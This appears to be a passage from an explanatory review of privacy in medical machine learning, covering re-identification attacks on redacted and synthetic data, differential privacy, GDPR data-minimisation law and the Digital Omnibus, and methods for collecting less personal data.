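Attackers can also try to recover redacted text. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, tested this on 127 redacted judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Their program retrieves related documents, uses a language model to guess one redacted passage, inserts the guess and moves on to the next. It restored the exact text of 15.3% of the passages when it could consult general material, and 57.2% when it also had the original judgments.

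Even the lower figure may be too high for most situations, because the general material included AI-written summaries of the original cases. *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (Ochs and Habernal, 2026) questions the reported success of such attacks more broadly. A public judgment may have been in a model's training data, which is much less likely for a private medical note. But Charpentier and Lison used a small model with four billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better.

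An attacker can often find a patient's medical note without a name. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested this on patient descriptions from American medical exam questions, with an attacker who knew three facts about a patient. The attacker found the right note 92% of the time in the original collection and 79% of the time after Microsoft's Azure redaction tool had processed it. The tool removes names, addresses and dates but leaves the history of the illness, without which the note would be useless to a researcher.

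Some methods apply differential privacy to the text itself. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of it for numbers such as ages and salaries. Other methods replace each word with a randomly chosen similar one, which gives a guarantee per word. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) points out that the privacy budgets for each word add up, so a 200-word note with ε = 3 per word has a total ε of 600. It also found that language models can often infer the original meaning from the surrounding words. The sender can use the same models to tidy up the text before releasing it, which sometimes improves privacy as well.

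*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that swapping words in a prompt may not help, because a reader can still guess the illness if the prompt names a similar drug instead of the real one. It does consider redaction good enough for someone who wants quick help with casual emails, but not for company secrets.

### Releasing invented records

Synthetic data go further by replacing every record. The hospital trains a generator, a model that learns the patterns in the real records, and releases samples from it. If a third of the real patients over 70 have high blood pressure, so do about a third of the synthetic ones, but no row is meant to describe an actual patient. For text, the generator can be a language model that writes whole medical notes.

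Sharing synthetic data can still harm patients even though no real record leaves the hospital, because the generator is itself a trained model and can memorise records as other models can. Suppose only one patient is a professional diver with a rare blood disorder. If a synthetic patient has both features, anyone who knows the diver can suspect that he was in the training data. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that an exact match between a synthetic record and a real one doesn't prove memorisation, since two people may happen to share the same values, and that finding no matches doesn't prove privacy either.

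In 2022, Theresa Stadler and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on synthetic data. They trained generators repeatedly, with and without a chosen person's record, and tested whether an attacker who saw only the synthetic data could tell if the record had been used. For some people, especially unusual ones, the attacker could. Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data offered no better balance of privacy and usefulness than older anonymisation methods, and that a hospital couldn't predict which patients synthetic data would protect. Retraining for each person takes a lot of computing, so developers often choose tests that take less. *CoRTeC* (2026), for example, tests 3,000 training records against 3,000 others without retraining for each one.

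Many developers use an even simpler check based on the distance to the closest record, or DCR. In the version in *ReMIA* (2026), the hospital keeps some real records out of training. It then calculates the share of training records that are closer to a synthetic record than to any of the records it kept out. If that share is well above half, the generator has probably stayed too close to its training data.

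*The DCR Delusion* (2025) shows that such tests miss obvious leaks and that a larger distance doesn't mean a lower risk. In a table with 15 columns, for example, a synthetic row can copy the one value that is unique to a patient but differ in the other 14. The row is then far from the patient's record and passes the test. The paper recommends testing with membership inference attacks instead.

Synthetic text also leaks information about the data used to train its generator. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) planted invented passages, called canaries, in the training data and tried to detect them from the generated text alone. Very strange canaries are the easiest to detect with access to the model itself. They worked poorly here because the generator rarely writes anything like them, so an auditor who used only those would underestimate the leak.

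### Generators with differential privacy

If a hospital trains the generator with differential privacy, it gets a privacy guarantee. Post-processing can't weaken that guarantee, so the hospital can release as many synthetic records as it likes.

Language models are trained with DP-SGD for this. For tables, a common method counts the patients with each combination of values in a pair of columns, such as age band and diagnosis, adds noise to the counts, and generates records that fit them. A table with 15 columns has 105 pairs. If the hospital divides a budget of ε = 1 equally among them, each count is off by about 105 patients on average. That error hardly matters for a group of 10,000, but it is larger than a group of 50. Better methods measure only the most informative pairs, which reduces the noise but can lose patterns in the remaining columns.

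*Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) used AIM, a method of this type, to prepare survey answers and data from Oura fitness rings for public release. At ε = 10, a membership attack on eight people with easily linked records largely failed. But the attack relied on the distance to the closest synthetic record, so it may miss the same privacy leaks that DCR tests miss.

For text, the loss of quality can be severe. Xin and colleagues measured how much of the original information their attacker could recover from several versions of the exam notes, and how well a language model could answer the exam questions using each version.

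| Version of the notes | Information recovered | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 69% |
| Azure redaction | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4o rewrites in three rounds | 47% | 62% |
| Synthetic | 48% | 61% |
| Synthetic, ε = 1,024 | 10% | 42% |
| Synthetic, ε = 3 | 8% | 41% |
| No notes at all | – | 44% |

The notes with differential privacy were less useful than no notes. One of them describes a man with no abnormalities on examination, then lists tenderness all over his back and limbs. An ε of 1,024 guarantees practically nothing, so the drop from 48% to 10% probably occurred because the notes bore so little relation to the patients. The generator was GPT-2, and a current model would very likely write better notes. The 48% for ordinary synthetic notes may overstate memorisation, because the generator received each exam question with its answer and could infer part of the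 patient's story from them.

### Patients who resemble few others

All these methods lose the most information about small groups. To make a 91-year-old man look like two other patients, the hospital may have to widen the top age band to 70–99, which makes the age of everyone in it less precise, or delete his record. The American agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, withholds any count of fewer than 11 patients, and *PrivMeSA* (2026) adopts this rule as its threshold for re-identification. People with rare diseases and members of small ethnic groups are the first to be left out of such tables.

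People with unusual records are most at risk when data are released without privacy protection, since isolated records are generally the easiest to attack. A synthetic data generator may expose these records unless it uses differential privacy, which tends to make them look more like the majority's. A disease model trained on the altered data will probably work less well for these people, and its overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. If a group makes up 1% of patients, getting every one of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

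### Where altered data are good enough

Synthetic records suit software testing and teaching, where no patient's treatment depends on their accuracy. They also let an outside researcher write and debug an analysis before the hospital runs the final version on the real data and returns only the result. Pseudonymised or generalised tables suit a known team working under contract on a secure system. They prevent team members from recognising a patient by accident, while the contract and access controls guard against deliberate attempts.

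Publishing detailed records or interviews for anyone to download is much harder to justify. The publisher can't recall the copies, and attackers keep getting better tools. GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42% of the people in Wen and Li's 143 interviews without extra protection when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95%. A difference in model size may explain part of the gap, but texts that seem safe today will still be online when newer models are released.

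## What the law means by data minimisation

Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The UK kept this wording after it left the EU. The requirement also limits what data a hospital may collect, whereas the hospital can encrypt, mask or replace records only after it has collected them.

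Personal data means any information about someone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Staab and colleagues note that this includes IP addresses, cookies and online behaviour, and that many privacy studies overlook data that are already public. The duty to minimise data falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In the running example, the hospital is the controller, and the cloud company is a processor, which acts on the hospital's instructions.

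### Adequate, relevant and necessary

Data are adequate if they are sufficient for the purpose, so the duty can sometimes require more data. A model trained only on records of patients under 50 may be unreliable for 80-year-olds, so a hospital that wants to use it for them may need to add older patients' records to the training data.

Data are relevant if they have a real connection to the purpose. A patient's employment history is relevant to a model that predicts asbestos-related lung disease, but hardly to one that predicts appendicitis.

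Necessity is usually the hardest test to pass. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection*, an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. Employment history may be relevant to lung disease but unnecessary if a scan predicts the disease just as well. The word "reasonably" leaves some room for judgement, and the GDPR doesn't specify how much accuracy a hospital must give up to collect less data.

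The Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final say on EU law, applied the necessity test to customers' titles in *Mousse* (C-394/23, January 2025). The French rail company SNCF Connect made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" so that it could address them personally. The Court held that collecting titles wasn't indispensable for selling a train ticket, since the company could use a neutral greeting.

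All three tests depend on the purpose. If the hospital wants to predict one disease, it can check each column of data against that aim, but almost any data looks relevant to a purpose such as "to improve our services". The GDPR therefore requires purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate" under a separate duty called purpose limitation.

### The neighbouring duties

Several GDPR duties overlap with data minimisation, and an organisation can comply with one while breaching another.

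| Duty | What the hospital must do | Techniques the article names |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) | process no more data than the purpose needs | none |
| Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b) | not reuse data for an incompatible purpose | none |
| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | not keep data in identifiable form longer than the purpose needs | none |
| Security, Article 32 | protect data against theft, loss and unauthorised access | encryption and pseudonymisation |
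| Data protection by design, Article 25 | build all the principles into its systems from the start | pseudonymisation |

Encrypting the answers to an unnecessary question may satisfy the security requirement in Article 32 but not the data minimisation requirement in Article 5(1)(c). If a hospital collects only the blood values it needs but keeps them under patients' names for decades after the project ends, it breaches the storage limitation principle.

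The GDPR mentions encryption in two other places. Under Article 6(4), encryption and pseudonymisation can count in favour of reusing data for a new purpose. Under Article 34, an organisation need not tell people about a data breach if encryption made the stolen data unreadable. The regulation never names encryption as a way to minimise data.

Article 25 gives pseudonymisation as an example of a measure that puts principles "such as data minimisation" into practice. It also requires organisations to process, by default, only the data necessary for each purpose. This requirement covers the amount collected, the extent of processing, the storage period and accessibility. Techniques that hide records from a server can help with accessibility, but they do little to reduce the amount collected.

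Medical research has more freedom under purpose limitation, because the GDPR does not treat scientific research as incompatible with the original purpose. A hospital may therefore be able to train a research model on records it collected for treatment. But Article 89 requires safeguards that ensure data minimisation, and researchers must do the work without identifying anyone if they can.

### California, Brazil and Maryland

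California's privacy law requires a business to collect, use, retain and share personal information only as "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purposes for which it collected the information. Under the state's regulations, whether a business meets this standard depends on the minimum information it needs, the possible harm to consumers, and any safeguards against that harm, such as encryption or automatic deletion. Encryption can therefore help to justify collecting data in California, while Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR has no such allowance.

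Brazil's general data protection law is closer to the GDPR. Its principle of "necessity" requires organisations to limit processing to the minimum needed for their purposes and to use only data that is relevant, proportionate and not excessive.

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act took effect in October 2025 and has applied to companies' processing of data since April 2026. It lets a company collect only data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide "a specific product or service" that the person requested, so the company can't collect more by announcing a broader purpose. The company's processing of sensitive data, including health data, must be strictly necessary for that product or service, even if the person consents.

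Suppose a company with a step-counting app also wants to record users' heart rates to train a health model. In California, the company could try to justify this by telling users about the purpose and protecting the data well. In Maryland, it would have to show that the app needs heart rates to count steps, which it doesn't. Neither law covers most ordinary hospital records, because both exempt health information protected by HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law.

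### A court ruling and a fine

The most important ruling on data minimisation so far is *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, October 2024). Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had received Facebook adverts aimed at gay people, although his profile didn't mention his sexual orientation. Meta also collected data about what its users did on other websites and apps. The Court of Justice held that a social network may not use all the personal data it obtains about someone for targeted advertising without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data.

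The Court established that a company can't treat all the data it holds as necessary just because more data would make its adverts more accurate. It did not say how many months of data would be acceptable and left the details to the Austrian courts. AI developers make a similar argument about their models, though the ruling concerned only advertising.

Regulators have also fined companies for collecting or exposing too much data. Staab and colleagues note that penalties connected with data minimisation have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. In September 2022, the Irish regulator fined Meta €405 million over Instagram, which had let users aged 13 to 17 open business accounts that displayed their phone number or email address to anyone. The regulator found that this breached data minimisation and several other rules, including data protection by design. Encrypting Instagram's servers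 would not have prevented the exposure, because the app itself published the details.

### What regulators expect from AI developers

The UK's ICO says in its guidance on AI that data minimisation applies to machine learning even though it generally needs a lot of data. Developers can process personal data, but they must work out what their purpose requires and process only that. The ICO warns that data scientists may by default collect as much as possible without considering whether less would do. It wants organisations to map every stage of a project that might use personal data and to consider how to use less of it from the design phase onwards, including for AI systems they buy from someone else. Developers should delete intermediate files, such as compressed copies made for a transfer, as soon as they no longer need them.

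The ICO accepts that using less data can make a model less accurate or less fair, and that organisations may have to balance data minimisation against accuracy and fairness. The hospital can use this to defend keeping a column that improves predictions for a small ethnic group, but it should be able to show the improvement.

France's regulator, the CNIL, says in recommendations published in 2024 and 2025 that data minimisation does not rule out very large training sets. It says developers should select and clean the data to avoid personal information they don't need. When they collect web pages automatically, they should set precise criteria beforehand, delete irrelevant data, and leave out websites that object to the practice. They should also exclude some sites because of their content, such as health forums.

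The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed AI training in Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024. Most developers rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets an organisation process personal data without consent if the processing is necessary for its interest and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. The EDPB says a developer therefore has to consider whether it could achieve its aim with less personal data or none.

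None of the three regulators sets a maximum size for a dataset, and all expect developers to explain their choices. This makes the duty workable for AI companies but makes compliance hard to judge from outside.

### When a trained model is personal data

A hospital that publishes an anonymous model has no further GDPR duties for the model itself. But if the model contains patients' personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis to share it, and patients may have the right to ask for access to their data or its erasure.

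Some models contain records from their training data by design. The ICO gives the example of k-nearest neighbours, which makes a prediction for a new patient by looking up the most similar patients in those records. A hospital that gives such a model to another clinic is therefore transferring personal data.

Regulators have disagreed about whether language models, which don't store text in readable form, contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that they don't, because training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships. On this view, storing a model doesn't count as processing personal data, although a company's use of it might.

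The EDPB took a stricter view in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone extracts training data about a person from the model itself, and that someone obtains such data through queries, even by accident. A model built to provide information about particular people can't be anonymous. For other models, regulators have to decide case by case, and the assessment must cover all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

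The technical evidence supports the EDPB's approach. Cooper and colleagues recovered long passages of famous books from a model that stored only numbers, and Ronaghi and colleagues recovered parts of patients' notes. It matters to a patient whether someone can get her diagnosis out of the model, whatever format the model stores it in. But the evidence also shows how much models differ. A small disease model with one weight for age and one for each of five blood values has little room to store anyone's record.

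Developers can support a claim of anonymity by showing how they selected the data, how they trained the model and how well it resisted attacks such as membership inference and data extraction. The EDPB counts differential privacy among the useful training methods but doesn't say what ε would make a risk "insignificant", so a developer who trains a model with an ε of 8 can't know beforehand whether a regulator would accept that value.

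The classification also matters if the developer broke the law during training. A regulator can fine the developer and may order it to delete the unlawfully processed data or even the model. But if the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of its later use. If the model still contains personal data, another company that wants to use it should check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

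### When the recipient has no key

Pseudonymised data are personal data for the hospital that holds the list of names. The main question in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, September 2025) was whether they are also personal data for a recipient without the list.

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that winds up failing banks, asked the bank's shareholders and creditors for comments. It sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their data.

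The Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal for everyone. If technical and organisational measures really prevent Deloitte from identifying who wrote the comments, by any means it is reasonably likely to use, the comments may not be personal data for Deloitte. But they remained personal data for the SRB. The SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected the comments, so it had to mention Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

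The same reasoning probably applies to encrypted data, although the Court didn't rule on that. A cloud company that runs a model on homomorphically encrypted records has no key and no realistic way to get one, so the records may not be personal data for that company. With multi-party computation, the answer probably depends on whether the server operators could realistically combine their shares. In *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016), the Court held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or it takes disproportionate effort. A legal ban on pooling shares could therefore strengthen the operators' case that the shares are not personal data for them.

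Encryption can take the cloud company outside the GDPR, but the hospital holds the key. The records are therefore still personal data for the hospital, and it still has to justify collecting them.

The test also becomes harder to pass as identifying people gets cheaper. Lermen and colleagues' AI agent identified forum users for a few dollars each. Someone who receives coded interviews and has access to such an agent may realistically be able to identify some of the speakers, even if the list of names is secure. A table with a few broad age bands is much less vulnerable.

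### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing several of these rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree before the changes become law. The table shows how the Council's position has developed.

| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, April 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
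|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | depends on whether the organisation holding the data can identify the person | unchanged | unchanged |
| Pseudonymised data | Commission sets criteria for when they stop being personal | EDPB issues an opinion | new rules, with help from the EDPB |
| Legitimate interest for AI | new article confirms it | article removed | article restored |
| Sensitive data in AI | new exception to the ban | only for incidental, leftover data | exception with added safeguards |

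The Commission's definition would have applied the reasoning of *EDPS v SRB* across the whole GDPR. In *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, the law firm Noerr considers the Council's rejection of this change a missed opportunity. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. They wanted the definition to describe what personal data are rather than what they aren't, according to the IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also objected to the Commission deciding when pseudonymised data fall outside the law.

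In April 2026, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note to its draft, proposed leaving the definition unchanged and adding an Article 29a on pseudonymisation. The EDPB would have to issue an opinion, not directly binding, on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents anyone except the controller from identifying a person. A draft of 3 September went further, stating that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual, according to the regulatory news service MLex.

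The Council adopted its position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the current definition and added standards for pseudonymisation. The dispute is now about AI. In April, the Council's presidency had argued that an article on legitimate interest was pointless because regulators already accept that basis for AI, and warned that singling out AI would conflict with the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. The October text still includes such an article, now numbered 88bis.

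In *AI*, the privacy organisation noyb, which Schrems founded, calls this article a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that companies could use almost any personal data "in the context of AI", including old chats and data about people who were never their customers. It adds that the article's safeguards only repeat existing duties.

The article would make it easier for AI companies to defend their legal basis. But they would still have to comply with Article 5(1)(c), which none of the changes described here would rewrite. A company would still have to show that it needed the old chats, though this requirement would protect people little if regulators accepted "training AI" as a sufficient purpose.

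Other critics think the Council has been too cautious. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the then-current draft for moving much of the reform into non-binding explanations and EDPB guidance, and for giving the EDPB a larger role.

Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb says Germany supported the AI article. Both may be true, since Germany's known objections concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Parliament is due to agree its own position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council, so the GDPR's existing text still applies at the end of 2026.

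### Can large models be trained under this rule?

Companies that train large language models argue that they can't know in advance which of billions of web pages will be useful, and that removing every personal detail is impossible at that scale. In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted much of this in a preliminary ruling in May 2025, when a consumer organisation tried to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court found that training requires large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably and completely anonymise. It saw no equally effective method that would interfere less with people's rights.

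Sensitive data make the problem worse because the GDPR generally prohibits processing information about health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, and any large collection of web pages contains some of this information. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that a strict reading of this ban would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful. That argument explains why the Council wants an exception, but it doesn't show that developers need to keep the sensitive data they find.

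Opponents reply that "training a general-purpose model" is hardly a limit. Such a model is meant to answer questions about anything, so no text is clearly irrelevant to it, and any extra text that improves it slightly can be called necessary. Meta could have defended its advertising in the same way, but the Court of Justice didn't allow the company to use all its data indefinitely.

The disagreement is partly about whether each item of data has to be necessary or only each kind. A model trained on billions of pages would be practically the same without any one person's blog, so no single blog is necessary, but the developer would lose a great deal by removing them all. Regulators seem to avoid this problem by looking at sources and types of data. A developer may need blogs in general, but not forums where patients discuss their illnesses or the phone numbers at the bottom of a page. It can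 leave these out and still train on a large scale, and Staab and colleagues note that careful minimisation can improve a model.

On this reading, data minimisation is compatible with large models, but the duty is much weaker for a chatbot's developer than for a hospital, even though the developer processes information about far more people. A hospital predicting one disease can test whether it needs each column of data. The developer's purpose is so broad that few types of data are clearly unnecessary.

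## Methods for using less personal data, and what they achieve

A hospital can test whether it needs a column of data by leaving the column out, retraining its disease model and comparing the accuracy. Since about 2020, researchers have been turning the duty of data minimisation into calculations like this. They often find that a model needs much less data than an organisation holds, but that removing data can protect people less than expected.

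### Fewer people, fewer facts or less detail

According to *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022), the European Data Protection Board interprets the duty to minimize data as covering the volume, types and level of detail of personal data. Suppose the hospital's table has 10,000 patients and 20 columns, or 200,000 entries. One patient is 67 and lives in postcode 4051.

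| Method | What the hospital keeps | Entries left | What it holds on this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people | 5,000 patients, 20 columns | 100,000 | all 20 facts, or none |
| Fewer attributes | 10,000 patients, 10 columns | 100,000 | 10 exact facts, such as age 67 |
| Coarser attributes | 10,000 patients, 20 columns in bands | 200,000 | age 60–69, postcode 40** and so on |

The first two methods leave the same number of entries but affect the patient very differently. Staab and colleagues point out that using fewer people lowers the risk across the population but doesn't protect those who remain. It may even raise their risk, because if the hospital trains for just as long on half as many patients, the model is trained on each record twice as often and is more likely to memorise it.

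Statisticians have long removed columns to make models simpler and more accurate, a practice called feature selection. The remaining columns keep their full detail, and finding the useless ones usually requires a complete table. To avoid collecting complete data from everyone, the hospital could collect all 20 columns from a few hundred volunteers, test which are useful, and ask everyone else only for those.

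### Minimisation as an optimisation problem

Ganesh, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, define the task mathematically: remove as many entries as possible while keeping the model's error within a set margin. The hospital may remove different entries for different patients. Smoking history might matter for a patient with borderline blood values but add nothing for one whose values are already alarming. In symbols, the hospital should

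minimise the number of entries kept in B, subject to J(θ̂) − J(θ*) ≤ α,

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ ⊙ Bᵢ), yᵢ)

B is a grid the same shape as the table that marks each entry as kept or removed. xᵢ ⊙ Bᵢ is what remains of patient i's record, and yᵢ indicates whether that patient developed the disease. The model f has parameters θ, written θ* after training on all the data and θ̂ after training on what is left. J is the average error on the complete original records, and α is the margin.

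The outer level of the problem is choosing which entries to keep, and the inner level is training a model on them. The hospital must train a model on each choice before it can tell whether that choice is acceptable, and even a table with four patients and five columns allows about a million choices. Finding an exact solution is therefore infeasible for real data.

Ganesh and colleagues approximate it by fixing the number of entries to keep, searching for the set that gives the best model, and adjusting the number until the loss is just within the margin. One of their search methods is an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with many random sets and repeatedly alters and recombines the best ones.

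They tested this on the records of 11,162 bank customers from a telephone marketing campaign and on 1,797 images of handwritten digits. On the bank data, the evolutionary algorithm could remove all but 18.75% of the entries with a 2% loss in accuracy, and all but 6.25% with a 5% loss. On the digits, even ordinary feature selection removed a lot of the data, because the pixels at the edge of the images are always blank. Both datasets are small and contain a lot of redundancy, so a model for a rare disease may need a much larger share of its data.

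The results also make it harder to say which data is necessary in the legal sense. Ganesh and colleagues ran the evolutionary algorithm five times on the bank data, keeping a quarter of the entries each time. No two selections overlapped by more than 25.51%, about as much as two random selections of that size would. Hardly any particular entry was therefore necessary, even though the bank needed some of its data.

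### Why removed data can come back

The study's main finding is that privacy risks don't fall at the same rate as the size of the dataset. Ganesh and colleagues imagined a thief who steals the reduced data and tries two attacks. In reconstruction, the thief fills in the missing entries. In re-identification, the thief has a record of a known person and ranks the stolen records by how well they match it. The re-identification score is 1 if the right record ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on, averaged over everyone.

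On the digits dataset, the re-identification score stayed close to 1 for most algorithms even after they had removed about 80% of the data. Risk matched dataset size more closely on the bank data, but the algorithms could still shrink the dataset further without a corresponding gain in privacy. Reconstruction risk remained significant for both datasets at the smallest sizes tested.

Reconstruction works because facts about a person are correlated. Suppose the hospital deletes its patients' weight but keeps their waist measurement. The average patient weighs 78 kg with a standard deviation of 15 kg, and has a waist of 94 cm with a standard deviation of 12 cm. If the correlation between the two is 0.9, the best estimate for a patient with a waist of 118 cm is

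78 + 0.9 × (15/12) × (118 − 94) = 105 kg

The thief's typical error falls from 15 kg to about 6.5 kg. This requires only general statistics, which published health surveys may provide.

The same correlation makes weight look unnecessary. If waist size already gives the model most of the information that weight would, dropping weight reduces accuracy only slightly, but it also hides little. The researchers relied on this correlation when they used one statistical procedure both to fill the gaps before training and to carry out the reconstruction attack. Deleting a fact protects a patient much better if nothing else in the record predicts it.

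Re-identification, by contrast, is possible because a record with many columns can remain unique even after most of them are removed. A few film ratings, for example, were enough to identify a Netflix subscriber. Feature selection hardly reduced this risk in either dataset, because the columns it kept could still single people out. Removing whole people at random reduced the risk in proportion to the number removed, because their records were no longer in the data.

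The re-identification test assumes a strong attacker who already has the person's complete original record. A real attacker would usually know less and succeed less often, but the test still shows that the number of deleted entries is a poor measure of protection.

Ganesh and colleagues also gave each column a privacy score, which was worse for columns with many distinct values, such as phone numbers, and used it to help choose which entries to remove. On the digits, this cut the re-identification risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. A similar score for columns that correlate strongly with others reduced reconstruction, but by less. Giving too much weight to privacy made the trade-off worse, though it was still better than ignoring privacy.

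### Asking for less at prediction time

A trained model also needs data about each new patient, but may not need full detail. In *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models*, Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020) developed a way to find out how much detail is needed without retraining the model. They train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the model's predictions. If the only questions about age are whether a patient is over 50 and over 65, the hospital can replace the exact age on its form with three bands. The method then merges bands until the model's predictions change more often than the hospital allows.

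One test used an American survey and a neural network that predicted whether people were happily married. The network could do this without their marital status, and the answer about general happiness could be reduced to whether someone was "very happy". The team scored the risk of disclosure from 0 to 1, where 1 means that no two people gave the same combination of answers. The score was 0.788 for the original answers and 0.771 for the coarsest version that left every prediction unchanged. Allowing 2% of predictions to change lowered the score to 0.047 and left 222 different combinations among the 2,446 people in the test, or about 11 people per combination.

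That is a large gain for a small loss, but the network was right only 67% of the time to begin with. The method also achieved less on a set of loan records. The coarser version still had 54 age ranges, so a form based on it would ask for a nearly exact age. The low score probably depends on software that replaces each person's whole record with a typical one. This software can run on the patient's device, so the hospital never gets the exact answers.

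Later methods choose the questions separately for each person. Staab and colleagues describe one that stops collecting a person's attributes once the model's prediction is sufficiently certain. A patient whose blood values make the prediction clear might answer three questions, while another answers ten.

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, extended the idea to chatbots. Their program can keep each personal detail in a prompt, make it vaguer ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or replace it with a placeholder. It starts with the most protective version and restores details step by step until the chatbot's answer is as good as its answer to the full prompt. In tests on real conversations with GPT-5, the program could replace 85.7% of the personal details with placeholders and had to keep only 5.7% in their original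 form. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model small enough for a phone, it could replace only 19.3%.

A more capable model can apparently work with less information about its user, which is an argument for sending a redacted prompt to a large model instead of the full prompt to a weak one. But the search for details that can be removed compares each result with the answer to the full prompt, so the provider has already seen everything. To protect users, a program would have to predict which details are unnecessary before sending the prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that language models of all sizes do this badly. They tend to make details vaguer when they could remove them, and so reveal more than the task requires.

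### When the average hides the losers

Recommendation systems were an early test of minimisation because they work without personal data, though less well. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) distinguished global minimisation, which requires the average quality of recommendations to stay within a margin, from per-user minimisation, which requires quality to stay within that margin for every user.

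In one study, researchers used film ratings on a scale from 0.5 to 5 stars and limited how many ratings some users gave the system. Limiting these users to 15 random ratings each left 79% of their data unused. The typical error in predicting a rating rose from 0.915 to 0.963 stars for a method that compares users with similar tastes, and from 0.818 to 0.828 for one that summarises each user and film as a short list of numbers. Even with a single rating per user, the second method's error was only 0.876.

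So the system could meet the global standard with far less data, but some individuals lost much more than the average, and the team could not reliably predict which ones. Six characteristics, such as the number of ratings and the variety of films, explained little of the variation in most tests, though losses were less predictable for users with few ratings or unusual tastes. A company could therefore satisfy a regulator on average performance while its service became much worse for people it couldn't identify in advance.

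The good averages also depended on other people's data. The system had complete ratings from 70% of users and limited the number of ratings only for the remaining 30%. If everyone had given only 15 ratings, the recommendations might have been considerably worse.

*Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) examines when an organisation should stop collecting data. As data is added, a model's error usually falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose the hospital's model has an error of 20% with 1,000 patients, and each doubling of patients cuts the error by a fifth. Adding a second thousand patients lowers the error by 4 percentage points, to 16%, but adding a ninth thousand lowers it by only about 0.4 points.

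The FIDO system collects data in small batches, retrains the model and fits a curve to its errors. It stops when the curve's slope, the improvement from one more piece of data, falls below a threshold. Earlier methods fitted a single curve to the whole process and so overestimated the benefit of more data. FIDO fits separate curves to the early, middle and late phases. On one set of business reviews, it stopped after collecting 42% of the available ratings, close to the 41% that was right in hindsight, while the usual single-curve method would have collected 61%.

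The hospital would still have to set the threshold. With a less demanding threshold on the same data, the right stopping point was 27%. A hospital can use the calculation to find out how much accuracy another thousand patients would add, but whether that improvement makes their records "necessary" is still a legal and medical judgement.

Collecting less data overall can also increase the burden on a few users. Shanmugam and colleagues tested methods that request the ratings a recommender system predicts with the least certainty. These methods needed less data in total but took much of it from a small group of users. Those users tended to get better recommendations in return, and some might have accepted the exchange if asked.

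Recent work tends to measure the remaining privacy risk directly instead of counting entries. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), on software that detects unusual events in video, compares many settings by privacy and accuracy and discards any setting that another one beats on both. The operator still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy, but can see how the remaining settings compare.

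### Checking for bias needs the data that minimisation removes

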